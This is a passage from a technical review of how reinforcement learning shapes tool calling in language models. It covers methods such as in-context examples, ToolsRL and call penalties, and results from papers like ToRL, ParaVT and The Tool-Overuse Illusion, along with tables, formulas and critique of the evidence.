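*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the supervised stage with a few solved examples, placed before each new question in the training prompts. Each example shows a model reasoning, sending a search query, reading the results and answering. GPT-5.2 wrote the examples for questions taken at random from the web. They make correct calls more frequent without any change to the model, so GRPO has successful calls to reinforce. The prompts contain three examples at first, later two and finally none, so that the model has to call the tool without them.

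The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and tested them on five other sets of factual questions. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers matched the reference exactly 49.1% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the best competing method. At 3 billion parameters, the scores were 40.2% and 31.1%. The number of valid searches kept rising after the examples were removed.

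These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the examples, because no run used the same reward without them. The closest comparison with a warm start is O²-Searcher, a 3-billion-parameter system that begins with supervised training. It averaged 37.3%, three points less, but almost all of the difference comes from TriviaQA, one of the five test sets.

The reward also helped. Answer accuracy made up 80% of it and correct format 20%, and a rollout that never searched lost a tenth of the format part, or 0.02 of the total. Even a deduction this small can matter because GRPO standardizes rewards within a group. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong, the format is otherwise perfect, and four rollouts searched. With a reward based only on the answer, every advantage would be zero. With the deduction, the four that searched get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. So part of the model's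 tendency to search may come from this penalty.

The 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.4% on TriviaQA when the schedule went from three examples to two to none. With an added one-example stage before none, it scored 20.8%, about half of what the untrained model got by answering directly. Ye and colleagues say the one-example stage taught the model to stop searching too early. The drop is so large that the run may have gone wrong, and the comparison doesn't include repeated runs that could show whether it did.

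They also tried the method on mathematics with a Python interpreter. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 64.1% on AIME 2024 and 51.7% on AIME 2025, and they list ReTool at 67.0% and 49.3%. Each gap is less than one problem out of 30. Feng and colleagues reported the same 67.0% for their 32-billion-parameter model, so the two methods may not have started from the same model.

### Rewarding the tool operation first

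*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* presents ToolsRL, which uses reinforcement learning from the start but changes the reward halfway. It needs questions for which the correct tool operation is known, and these are easy to get. Existing image collections mark where objects are, which shows what to enlarge. When a program rotates a document, the rotation that restores it is known. When a program draws a chart, the coordinates are known, which shows where to place a line or a point. The researchers collected about 23,000 such questions and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question.

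In the first stage, the model doesn't have to answer the underlying question. Given one about the label on a yellow fabric on a shelf, for example, it has to find and enlarge the things the question mentions and report which enlargements show them. The reward depends on how well the operation matches the known one. For enlarging, the score is

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 0.1\,FP + FN}$$

where TP counts the target's pixels inside the crop, FP the other pixels inside it, and FN the target's pixels that the crop missed. A crop that contains a whole 100-pixel target and 900 other pixels scores 0.69. With equal weights on both errors, it would score 0.18. The lower weight makes sense because extra background does little harm, whereas a missing target makes the crop useless. Compared with equal weights, it raised the average number of calls on a visual search test from 2.1 to 3.2 and accuracy from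 42.9% to 46.3%.

The first-stage reward averages two scores. One is the best score of any tool operation in the rollout, which encourages the model to try things. The other is the score of the operation behind the image the model names in its answer, so the model has to recognize which of its operations worked. After 200 training steps, the second stage begins, with ordinary questions and a reward for the answer and its format. The researchers trained the model with each score alone as well as with both:

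| Training | Rotated or flipped documents | Shrunken infographics | Visual search | Charts (ChartQA-Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 50.9 | 28.4 | 31.7 |
| Answer reward only | 62.6 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 37.6 |
| Tool and answer rewards together, one stage | 58.1 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 35.9 |
| Two stages, best operation only | 60.3 | 58.4 | 43.4 | 40.4 |
| Two stages, named image only | 65.4 | 61.4 | 39.7 | 37.7 |
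| Two stages, both scores | 77.3 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 38.8 |

Rewarding only the best operation produced very many calls in the first stage, many of them redundant, because a useless call did not lower the reward as long as another call in the rollout succeeded. Rewarding only the named image led the model to call tools relatively little. Neither score alone improved much on the plain answer reward. Combining them helped a great deal on the documents and infographics, but on charts the best-operation score alone did slightly better. Rewarding tool calls and answers at the same time did worse than rewarding answers alone on all four tests, and the model often reverted to text-only reasoning.

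The model kept making three to five calls per question through the second stage, which had no tool bonus. Training with the answer reward alone produced about one call per question, and adding a bonus for correct answers that used a tool raised that only modestly. The first stage probably made calls accurate enough to beat reasoning without them, so the answer reward would keep the model making them.

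More tool calls didn't help on every benchmark. On TableVQA, a set of questions about tables, the model scored 70.2%, compared with 70.6% when trained with the answer reward alone. The gain was largest on rotated and flipped documents, which needed the same repair the model had been trained on in the first stage.

When the researchers included documents that were already upright in the first-stage examples, the model learned to report the original image as the correct one without rotating anything. With only rotated and flipped documents, the document score rose from 67.1 to 79.4, and the average number of calls fell from 7.0 to 4.3.

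### Starting from a model that already writes code

In ToRL, Li and colleagues trained mathematics models without transcripts or tool rewards, but the models already wrote code in 40% of their responses at the start of training. If every question were equally likely to prompt code, only about one in 3,500 groups of 16 rollouts would contain none at that rate. At a rate of 2%, 72% of groups would contain none. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* reports that ZeroTIR, another 2025 project on mathematics, also found that useful code calls emerge gradually during training.

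Tool calling is easier to teach on tasks with a lot of arithmetic. Models have already seen a great deal of Python before this training, so they can write a loop that runs, whereas enlarging part of an image requires pixel coordinates in a special call format. The program's output is usually a short number that fits into the text, while a depth map is a new kind of input. Most importantly, reasoning in text fails most on long calculations, so a correct program is more likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

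This advantage isn't guaranteed in mathematics, though, because newer models reason much better in text. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* reports that the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct scores 47.4% on AIME 2025 in text and 16.3% with an interpreter. The study also started reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length. This version scored well at first but rarely called the interpreter, and by the end of training it made almost no calls, even though the reward added 0.1 for each one. After a warm start on real transcripts, it used the interpreter actively but ended up no better than the Instruct version.

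### What each method needs

| Method | What developers must provide | What they withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | In the studies above, 1,500 to 5,000 transcripts, usually from a stronger model | The transcripts, before reinforcement learning |
| Examples in the prompt | Three solved examples and room for longer prompts | The examples, in stages |
| Tool operations first | About 23,000 questions with known correct operations | The tool rewards, after the first stage |
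| No preparation | A model that already writes code, and tasks where code helps | Nothing |

Kang and colleagues' resampling of failed calls needs up to 25% more rollouts instead, but they used it after a warm start.

Tool labels suit operations with a clear right answer, such as turning a page upright. A web search rarely has one correct query, and many different programs can solve the same problem, so transcripts or examples in the prompt are more practical for search and code. Transcripts require a teacher that can already use the tools well, and such a teacher may not exist for a new tool, but a person can write three examples for a prompt by hand.

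Few experiments compare these methods directly, and in those that do, the models also differ in other ways. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* compares ToolsRL with Mini-o3, which builds on the same 7-billion-parameter model but uses a warm start and can only enlarge images. ToolsRL scored 77.3 on the rotated and flipped documents and Mini-o3 scored 52.9, which is unsurprising because Mini-o3 has no tool for rotating. On the visual search test, where enlarging is the right tool, Mini-o3 scored 55.1% and ToolsRL scored 46.5%.

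## What happens to tool use when only the answer is rewarded

An answer reward contains no term for tool calls, yet training with it can nearly eliminate them or triple their number. The outcome depends mainly on whether rollouts with a call succeed more often than rollouts without one, as the formula for the tool-use rate predicts. The three models that Hu and colleagues warm-started on different numbers of calls show both outcomes. The models had two tools, a Python interpreter and a routine that enlarges part of an image. The researchers tested each model on 6,431 questions before and after the same GRPO training:

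| Calls per tool-using example in the warm start | Change in accuracy from tool access, before GRPO | Tool-use rate before GRPO | Tool-use rate after GRPO | Accuracy with tools after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3 points | 67.7% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| 2 or 3 | −14.7 points | 58.5% | 20.8% | 67.7% |
| 4 or more | −20.1 points | 50.6% | 5.4% | 66.2% |

The more the tools hurt at the start, the fewer calls survived.

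The examples may explain why the calls hurt. The three sets had about the same total length, so examples with more calls had less room for reasoning before each one, averaging 161 tokens with four or more calls and 623 with one. From the 2,000 examples in the many-call set, Hu and colleagues then picked the 320 tool-using ones with the most reasoning per call, and repeated them to keep the amount of training equal. After GRPO, access to tools raised the resulting model's accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas it lowered the original model's by 2.7. A model trained on a random selection with a similar mix of examples scored 1.4 points lower overall. Tool use didn't always increase, though. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, it fell from 2.2% to 0.6%.

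### A tool that disappears while accuracy rises

Tool use can also vanish in a model that already knows how to use its tool. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, started from Mini-o3, the 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it to find small objects by repeatedly enlarging parts of an image. They trained it further with DAPO on 1,200 questions about spatial arrangement in photographs, such as which of two objects is higher or which way a person is facing. They tested it on 3DSRBench, which has 5,250 multiple-choice questions of this kind, and had the model answer each one eight times. Besides training with the answer reward alone, they tried banning the tool, adding a tool bonus for correct answers that used it, and adding a term called entropy regularization, with and without the ban:

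| Training | Accuracy on 3DSRBench | Tool-use rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | |
| Answer reward | 59.2% | about 20% to 2% |
| Answer reward, tool banned | 58.1% | 0% throughout |
| Answer reward and tool bonus | 59.9% | about 20% to 100% |
| Answer reward and entropy regularization | 62.9% | about 20% to 3% |
| Answer reward and entropy regularization, tool banned | 57.8% | 0% throughout |

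When only the answer was rewarded, the tool-use rate fell to about 2% by step 80 while accuracy kept rising. The rate also collapsed on a larger set of 6,000 questions, where it started at about 40%.

The kind of question probably explains the collapse. Mini-o3 learned to enlarge images on search tasks, where the target can be too small to recognize otherwise. The objects in 3DSRBench come in all sizes, and the answer often depends on how they relate across the whole picture, which an enlarged detail doesn't show. Kim and colleagues don't report separate accuracies for rollouts with and without a call, so this explanation remains an inference. They hypothesize that training favors the shorter route because a rollout with a call takes more steps and requires the model to interpret another image. Their setup already removed two technical penalties on long rollouts by excluding those that ran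 out of turns from the comparison, instead of counting them as failures, and by weighting the loss by token, as DAPO does.

The tool bonus prevented the collapse but improved accuracy by only 0.7 points over plain training. On CV-Bench-3D, a separate test of depth perception, the model trained with the bonus scored 74.5%, down from 77.6% before this training.

Kim and colleagues think the problem in both runs was a lack of variety. At step 40, they sampled 50 rollouts per training question and measured how much the enlarged regions overlapped, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions). Plain training scored 0.554 and training with the bonus scored 0.557, even though the bonus produced about three times as many enlargements. In one question about whether a man is facing a dressing room or a baby, the plainly trained model kept enlarging the man's upper body. The reasoning before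 each call also became more repetitive as training went on.

Entropy regularization counteracts this. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

It is zero if one token is certain, and with natural logarithms it is about 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. The method adds the average entropy of the rollouts to the training objective, multiplied by a weight

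$$\lambda_t = 0.03 \cdot \max(0,\; 0.9 - H_t)$$

where H_t is the average entropy in the current batch. At an entropy of 0.5 the weight is 0.012, and at 0.9 or above it is zero, so the extra term only acts when the model becomes too predictable. The researchers had first tried a fixed weight. Small values did nothing, and large ones led to text in mixed languages or endless repetition. With the adaptive weight, the overlap score fell to 0.494, and the enlarged regions in the question about the man now also included the baby's stroller.

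The best model therefore hardly used its tool at the end of training. Kim and colleagues conclude that tools act as scaffolding, because calls early in training lead the model to examine more of the evidence, and what it learns from this still helps once it answers without calling. In line with this, applying entropy regularization only during the first 60 steps gave 62.5%, almost as much as applying it throughout.

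### Did the vanished calls help?

The simplest evidence for scaffolding is the 1.1-point gap between plain training and training with the tool banned, which is about 58 of the 5,250 questions. The paper reports one score per condition and no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much two identical runs would differ. The scoring also adds some noise, because a language model extracted the chosen option from each answer. When people checked 128 answers per condition, they disagreed with its extraction on 3 from plain training, 8 from the run with the bonus and 7 from the run with entropy regularization.

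The 5.1-point gap between the two runs with entropy regularization is harder to dismiss, because tool calls during the test can't explain all of it. If the model called its tool in 3% of test rollouts, as it did at the end of training, those calls would add only 3 points even if every one corrected a wrong answer. The two scores are also fair to compare, since each is its run's best result on the benchmark. The comparison with plain training is less fair, since its 59.2% is the level at which accuracy leveled off.

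Another experiment used radiology questions and a model with different tools. Plain training scored 46.3%, the bonus 47.2% and entropy regularization 48.8%. The order is the same as in the earlier experiment, but the test had 451 questions, so the bonus beat plain training by 4 questions and entropy regularization beat it by 11. The researchers didn't include a run with the tools banned, so the experiment doesn't test the scaffolding claim.

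Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, ran a more direct test for another purpose. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO and an answer reward on about 15,000 questions, mostly about high-resolution images, once with a tool for enlarging the image and once without. They then tested all the models without the tool. If early calls improved later reasoning in text, the models that had trained with the tool should have scored higher:

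| Model | Trained with the tool, tested without | Trained and tested without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.1% | 67.8% |

They didn't, at least not noticeably. Across 21 checkpoints, the two runs of each model also differed by an average of 1.8 and 1.9 points in either direction, more than the 1.1 points in Kim and colleagues' comparison. The benchmarks differ, so this only roughly indicates how much such scores vary.

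*AdaTooler-V* seems to show the opposite. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 69.9% on four tests, while a version trained without tools averaged 65.5%. But the full model also had a warm start and a reward that depended on how useful tools were for each question. A version trained with tools but without these two additions averaged 65.9%, almost the same as the one without tools. Overall, the evidence for scaffolding is one sizable result in one study, found only when scaffolding was combined with entropy regularization.

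Ma and colleagues' results also suggest why calls may stop helping during training. They compared each model's answers with and without access to the tool and sorted the differences into gains (questions it got right only with access) and harms (questions it got wrong only with access). During training, the harms shrank steadily. The gains rose early and then leveled off in Qwen2.5-VL, and fell throughout in Qwen3-VL. Most of the improvement came from the models getting better at answering without the tool, which by their measure accounted for 70% of the change for Qwen2.5-VL and 78% for Qwen3-VL. As a model learns to answer more questions in text, p_text rises and a call can correct fewer of its answers, so the advantage of calling shrinks.

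A model can call a tool less often without having learned when a call is unnecessary. The researchers looked at 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong without the tool, both before and after training, and also got wrong after training when it had the tool. With the tool available, it made no call on 271 of them. The researchers examined 100 of those 271 and judged that it should have called the tool on 82. It did call the tool on the remaining 99 of the 370 questions, but in 52 cases it enlarged the wrong region, and in 37 it enlarged the right one and still answered wrongly.

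### Broken calls and inherited habits

Calls also fail if the software can't read them. *ParaVT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer questions about long videos. The model receives up to 64 still frames from the whole video and can request a closer look at several time windows at once. After a warm start on 97,000 examples, 30% of them with tool calls, it averaged 2.5 calls per rollout. The average fell to zero by the seventh step of GRPO, even though the reward included credit for correct formatting as well as for the answer. Six scores on long-video tests averaged 59.7% before GRPO and 59.9% after it, so accuracy didn't measurably fall when the model stopped calling the tool in training.

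Yang and colleagues identify two causes. First, the 64 frames often already contained the answer, so a call brought no advantage. Second, the model had trouble keeping to the format from its warm start. Its output was well formed when it always chose the most probable token, but when it sampled tokens during reinforcement learning, it often opened a call with a different tag from the one in its examples or never closed its reasoning. Within nine steps of GRPO, the share of rollouts with a properly closed final answer fell from 30% to 20%. Malformed calls lower p_tool even when the request is sensible, because the software can't run them.

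The researchers ran the same training on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model with much less tool use in its original training. It followed the format almost perfectly but made no tool calls in 520 steps. They call this contrast the tool prior paradox. Habits from a model's original training seem to make it try tools, but they also compete with the format that the warm start teaches. The researchers tried to avoid this conflict by teaching Qwen3-VL the other tag instead. During reinforcement learning, the model then wrote the tag from its original training in 5.4% of rollouts and the newly taught one in 1.8%. The evidence for the paradox comes from two models that differ in many other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, and they didn't repeat their runs.

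One of their remedies tests the idea that calls vanish when they bring no advantage. For each question, they randomly limited the model to 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 frames, so that some questions became hard to answer without a closer look. With this change alone, the model averaged 1.36 calls per rollout during training, compared with 0.02 under plain GRPO. This fits the idea, but the results from the full method are less clear. The full method also rewards proper formatting and well-formed calls, and it averaged 0.21 calls. Without the reward for well-formed calls, the average dropped to 0.04 even though the number of frames still varied, so limiting frames was evidently not enough in that run.

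In another experiment, the researchers added more examples with parallel tool calls to the warm start, which raised the model's score on one video test from 61.3% to 62.3%. After reinforcement learning, this stronger model made no tool calls. They suggest, among other explanations, that it could answer correctly without tools.

A model may also call tools more often in use than its call counts from training suggest. The final ParaVT model averaged 0.21 calls per rollout in training, but when it always wrote the most probable token, it called its tool on at least 99.6% of the questions in each of six test sets. The ParaVT paper doesn't report this figure for the model after plain GRPO, so it's unclear whether that model would also have called its tool when tested this way.

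### Calls that multiply

On mathematics, rewarding only the answer usually increases tool use. In both ToRL and ReTool, models came to write code in most of their responses. Xu and Wang trained their calculator model with a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others. Its working calls rose from less than one per rollout to about one, and its accuracy on Countdown improved.

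Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found much stronger growth in tool calls in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. They trained Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters with the ReTool recipe, including its warm start, and periodically tested them on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025 with up to 16 rounds of calls. The 7-billion-parameter model's call count rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training, and the 3-billion-parameter model's count rose especially fast.

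The idealized training process behind the formula for the tool-use rate also gives one for the call count. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average number of calls changes at the speed

$$A(1-A)\,(n_{\text{correct}} - n_{\text{wrong}})$$

where A is the share of correct rollouts, and n_correct and n_wrong are the average numbers of calls in correct and wrong ones. If 40% of rollouts are correct, and these make three calls on average while the wrong ones make two, the count grows at a speed of 0.24. If the wrong rollouts make more calls, for example because the model keeps retrying, the count falls. If the numbers are equal, it stays where it is, however many of the calls are pointless.

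The growth in calls suggests that, on the contest problems in training, attempts with more calls tended to succeed more often. Accuracy also rose, which supports this. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved 10.4% of AIME 2024 with 1.4 calls per problem, and after training it solved 40.0% with 4.5. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the same reward increased calls on hard problems and reduced them on easy ones. Its calls per problem rose from 1.4 to 3.2 on AIME 2024 and from 1.4 to 4.1 on AIME 2025, but fell from 1.0 to 0.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that it already solved more than 90% of the time.

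Zeng and colleagues nevertheless regard most of the growth as overuse, because during training all three models exceeded a limit called tool@1024. To set this limit, they had each model attempt every problem 1,024 times after its warm start, found the largest number of calls it needed to reach a correct answer to each problem, and averaged these numbers over the problems. But the limit is based on the model before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out any problems that the model learns to solve later, perhaps with more calls. Exceeding it is therefore weak evidence of overuse. Stronger evidence is that the researchers could later remove most of the calls with little loss of accuracy.

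They also argue that overuse is rational for a model that pays nothing for its calls. Suppose a correct answer is worth R, and the cost C of an attempt counts with weight λ. Calling a tool then pays only if

$$p_{\text{tool}} - p_{\text{text}} > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,(C_{\text{tool}} - C_{\text{text}})$$

The inequality adds a penalty for calls to the earlier condition for when training encourages them. Rewarding only the answer sets λ to zero, so the right side is zero and any improvement in accuracy justifies a call, even one hundredth of a percentage point. This explains calls that help a little, but not calls that lower accuracy, which the answer reward should discourage. Those calls may persist because the training problems are hard, so the model learns to call often and keeps doing so on easy questions. If easy questions do appear in training, most groups contain only correct answers and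 give no signal to stop calling.

### What unnecessary calls cost

To find out whether calls do harm on easy questions, Zeng and colleagues first had 16 models answer GSM8K questions eight times without tools. For each model, they counted a question as easy if it got at least half of these attempts right, and as hard otherwise. They then gave the models a Python interpreter and let them decide when to use it:

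| Models | Easy questions, without tools | Easy, with tools | Hard, without tools | Hard, with tools | Calls per easy question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six leading models of early 2026 | 93.2% | 86.4% | 16.4% | 46.0% | 0.53 |
| Four models trained for tool use by reinforcement learning | 93.2% | 89.9% | 18.3% | 29.1% | 1.42 |
| Six general open models, 3 to 32 billion parameters | 95.8% | 81.3% | 14.1% | 15.6% | 0.86 |

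Tools helped on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. The leading models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2. Newer versions have appeared since, so the figures may no longer describe the best systems.

The table somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Some questions landed in the easy group because the model got lucky in those eight attempts, and it would have scored lower on them in a second round even without tools. Likewise, some hard questions would have looked easier the second time. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores also look unreliable. It passed the threshold for only 360 of the 1,319 questions, fewer than a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which suggests a problem with the setup rather than with its arithmetic.

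The calls may not cause all of the harm either. GLM-4.6 lost 5.0 points on easy questions while making 0.09 calls per question, so calls alone would explain the loss only if more than half of them had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The tool description in the prompt may also distract the model. When Ma and colleagues showed their untrained models a tool description but didn't let them use the tool, accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL, though some of that loss may come from the models trying to make calls that the software refused.

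Zeng and colleagues' other measure, avg@1024, is less vulnerable to luck. It is the share of correct answers when a model attempts the same question 1,024 times without tools. They computed it for GSM8K and both AIME exams and compared it with the results of eight attempts with tools. For Qwen3-8B, tools helped most on questions with scores between 0.2 and 0.4 and began to hurt at about 0.8. But the model averaged 2.2 calls on questions with scores above 0.9, which it could nearly always solve alone, and often made none on questions with scores below 0.2, where tools could have helped.

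The researchers call this a knowledge epistemic illusion, meaning that a model misjudges what it can do without help. They tried to correct it with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. Both answers in a pair came from the same prompt, and the preferred one made fewer tool calls. The 32-billion-parameter ReTool model then made 82.8% fewer calls, and its GSM8K score rose from 87.3% to 94.2%, so many of its calls on easy questions had apparently been harmful. Qwen3-8B also improved on GSM8K, but its AIME 2024 score fell from 43.3% to 33.3%.

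Charging for calls during reinforcement learning worked more evenly. Zeng and colleagues continued training models that had already learned with the answer reward. A wrong answer still earned −1, and a correct one earned 1 minus 0.05 for each call, except that the correct attempts with the fewest calls earned the full 1. They also enlarged the groups from 16 to 32 rollouts to make it likelier that one of them contained a correct solution with few calls. The table gives accuracy, with calls per problem in parentheses:

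| Model | Reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Answer only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B | Answer, then call charge | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B | Answer only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B | Answer, then call charge | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

The researchers counted 66.7% fewer tool calls with the 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% fewer with the 32-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points in the smaller model and rose by less than a point in the larger one.

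The charge is small enough that a correct answer with the maximum of 16 calls still earns 0.2, far more than a wrong one. It also weighs more on easy questions, because only correct answers pay it. Leaving aside the exception for the fewest calls, n calls are worth making only if

$$p_{\text{tool}}\,(1 - 0.025\,n) > p_{\text{text}}$$

A model that is right 20% of the time using text alone gains from four calls if they raise its accuracy above 22.2%. A model that is already right 90% of the time can't gain from four calls, since even perfect accuracy would leave it no better off. This may be why the 7-billion-parameter model kept making more than two calls per problem on the AIME exams but almost stopped calling tools on GSM8K.

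Other penalties for tool use have hurt performance more. Kang and colleagues' penalty lowered their model's score by about six points. Zeng and colleagues first trained their models with rewards for the answer alone, and added a penalty only after the models had learned to solve problems with the tool.

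## How frequent tool use changes the way a model reasons

A model that uses tools can work out almost everything in text and run one program at the end to check the result, or it can run small programs from the start and use each output to choose its next step. Training can shift a model from checking at the end to experimenting early without changing its score.

### From late calculator to constant partner

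In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) used DAPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model that already reasons at length in text, on 10,000 competition problems. When the reward depended only on the answer, the model used Python as a calculator for the final steps. On AIME 2025, it wrote about 4,000 tokens before its first call and averaged 1.3 calls per attempt. Lin and Xu trained another version the same way, but gave correct rollouts a slightly higher advantage if the first call came early and a slightly lower one if it came late. That version made its first call after about 1,000 tokens and averaged 3.3 calls per attempt, and nearly all of its attempts included at least one call.

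On problem 30, a hard one, the original version made no tool calls in 4 of its 16 attempts, and its median was 2 calls per attempt. The version trained to call early used Python in all 16 attempts, with a median of 13 calls, and made more than 20 calls in a quarter of them.

Average accuracy on the exam's 30 problems did not change significantly. Lin and Xu read many transcripts and found no trivial programs that the model had inserted early just to raise its advantage, and about the same share of programs ran without errors. The early calls therefore seem to have been real attempts to solve the problems.

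Other researchers have also found models that call a tool only after they have done the reasoning themselves. *ASTER* (2026) uses the term "interaction collapse" for models that fall back on long reasoning in text, followed by trivial checks in code. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a far larger model, which ran Python to confirm what it had already worked out.

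More tool calls don't reliably mean better answers. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that transcripts that use more resources, counting both text and tool use, tend to be less correct, although hard problems probably require more resources anyway. *FormalProofBench* (2026) tested models on 200 graduate-level problems that require proofs a computer can check. The stronger models tended to run code early and search for known results only when they needed one, while others got stuck searching for lemmas that don't exist. Models that ran more code generally scored somewhat higher, but GPT-5 did relatively well with very few runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code and scored low.

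### Three ways to use an interpreter

Lin and Xu identified three patterns in their models' transcripts, though they don't say how often each occurs. In the pattern they call insight-to-computation transformation, the model reasons until a problem has a form that a program can search. One problem concerns a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, inscribed in a circle of radius a + b. It asks for how many pairs (m, n) up to 100 such a polygon exists with a and b different. The model set x = a/(a + b) and derived the condition

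$$m \arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n \arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

No simple formula solves this equation for x, so the model wrote a program that checked, for each of the 10,000 pairs, whether the difference between the two sides changed sign, which means that a solution lies in between. The program returned 940, which is correct. The check could have missed a pair with two solutions close together, because the sign would change and then change back, but no such pair exists here.

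In the exploration pattern, the model uses code to test a guess. Another problem asks for the largest λ such that, for any positive p, q, r and s, at least one of two related cubic polynomials has a root a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model set all four numbers to 1 and found a ratio |b|/|a| of √3. It then used Python to compute the roots for other values and got ratios of about 5.8, about 4.9 and one that was practically infinite. After finding nothing below √3, it turned to a proof.

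The model's experiments led it to the correct answer, √3, but did not show why it was correct, and the proof fails. Lin and Xu describe the proof as rigorous, but the model overlooked that a can be negative and so wrongly concluded that every non-real root has a ratio above √3. The polynomial z³ + 3z² + 3.01z + 1.01 has the required form, but its roots −1 ± 0.1i have a ratio of only 0.1.

The remaining pattern is using a program for arithmetic. Given three lengths in a triangle, the model had to find the perimeter of a smaller triangle. It planned the solution in text, placed the points on a coordinate grid, and used a program to compute the vectors, lengths and angle bisector. It could have done these calculations without the program, but one mistake would have made the answer wrong.

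### What a program can reach and text can't

Lin and Xu also offer a theory of why an interpreter helps. It starts from an earlier result, nicknamed the "invisible leash", according to which reinforcement learning only redistributes probability among transcripts that the model can already produce. The support of a model is the set of transcripts to which it gives a probability above zero. This set excludes very little, because a language model gives nearly every token at least a tiny probability. The empirical support is more useful because it contains only the transcripts y that have at least some minimum probability ε, given the problem x:

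$$\mathrm{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) \ge \varepsilon\,\}$$

Their first theorem states that for some ε and some family of problems, a model with a tool has everything in its empirical support that the same model has without the tool, and more besides. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and the same string whenever that input comes back. Suppose a solution y\* has to contain the oracle's output. A model that can call the oracle simply copies the output, but a text-only model has to guess all m bits. Since the two share the same network,

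$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = 2^{-m}\, p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x)$$

If the model with the tool writes this solution half the time and m is 20, the text-only model writes it about once in two million attempts. For any ε between these two probabilities, the solution is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text-only model. The model with the tool can still write any transcript without a call, with the same probability as the text-only model, so it loses no solutions. This holds only while the two networks are identical. Training with a tool changes the network, so a trained model can lose solutions as well as gain them.

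A random oracle is an extreme case, because no amount of thinking reveals its output. A model can carry out ordinary computations in text, given enough room, so Lin and Xu add an argument about length. They treat all transcripts that use the same algorithm as one strategy. A strategy is feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one transcript of it that fits. Their second theorem says that for every budget B there is a problem size n_B at which the text-only model's feasible strategies are only some of those feasible with a tool. (The printed theorem reverses the order and promises one size that works for every budget, but the proof establishes this version.)

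The proof compares how text-only and tool-using transcripts grow with the size of the problem. To count the primes of the form n² + 1 for n up to 10,000, a text-only model would have to test 5,000 even numbers. Even at ten tokens each, that takes 50,000 tokens, about three times the 16,384 that Lin and Xu allowed per response. A program can do the same count in two lines. If the limit on n rises to ten million, the program grows by three digits and the text grows to 50 million tokens.

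The advantage is smaller if the input is long. One of Lin and Xu's examples is a system of 1,000 linear equations, which Python can solve in one line, but the program still needs the million coefficients as input. The budget also ignores running time, so a program that would take a year counts as feasible. Most importantly, the theorem compares strategies, not problems. A text-only model that can't add up a million numbers one by one may know a formula for the sum. Contest problems usually have such shortcuts because they are meant to be solved by hand.

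*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment that supports the view that running the code is what matters. (OOD, or "out of distribution", refers to problems unlike those in training.) Researchers let models solve a task with code, then left the successful program and its output in the transcript but stopped running code. Over repeated revisions, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 0.2% to 0% and the 30-billion-parameter model's stayed at 0.4%, so seeing a working program and having a chance to reconsider did not help. When code could be run, the larger model often needed only one call, even on a harder version of the task, while the smaller one needed several rounds of running and repairing its program.

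The theory does not show whether training will find the new strategies. It counts a strategy as feasible even if the model would choose it only once in a billion attempts, and GRPO, which samples eight or sixteen rollouts per question, would almost never sample such a strategy. Even when a model has a tool, reinforcement learning can only strengthen calls that the model sometimes makes.

### How many more problems the model solves

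Lin and Xu tested their theory with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. At large k, this measures what a model can do at all, more than what it does reliably. A model that solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256. Earlier work on text-only models had found that reinforcement learning raises pass@1 but often lowers pass@k for large k, until the original model overtakes the trained one. Lin and Xu's tool-using model stayed ahead of the text model throughout:

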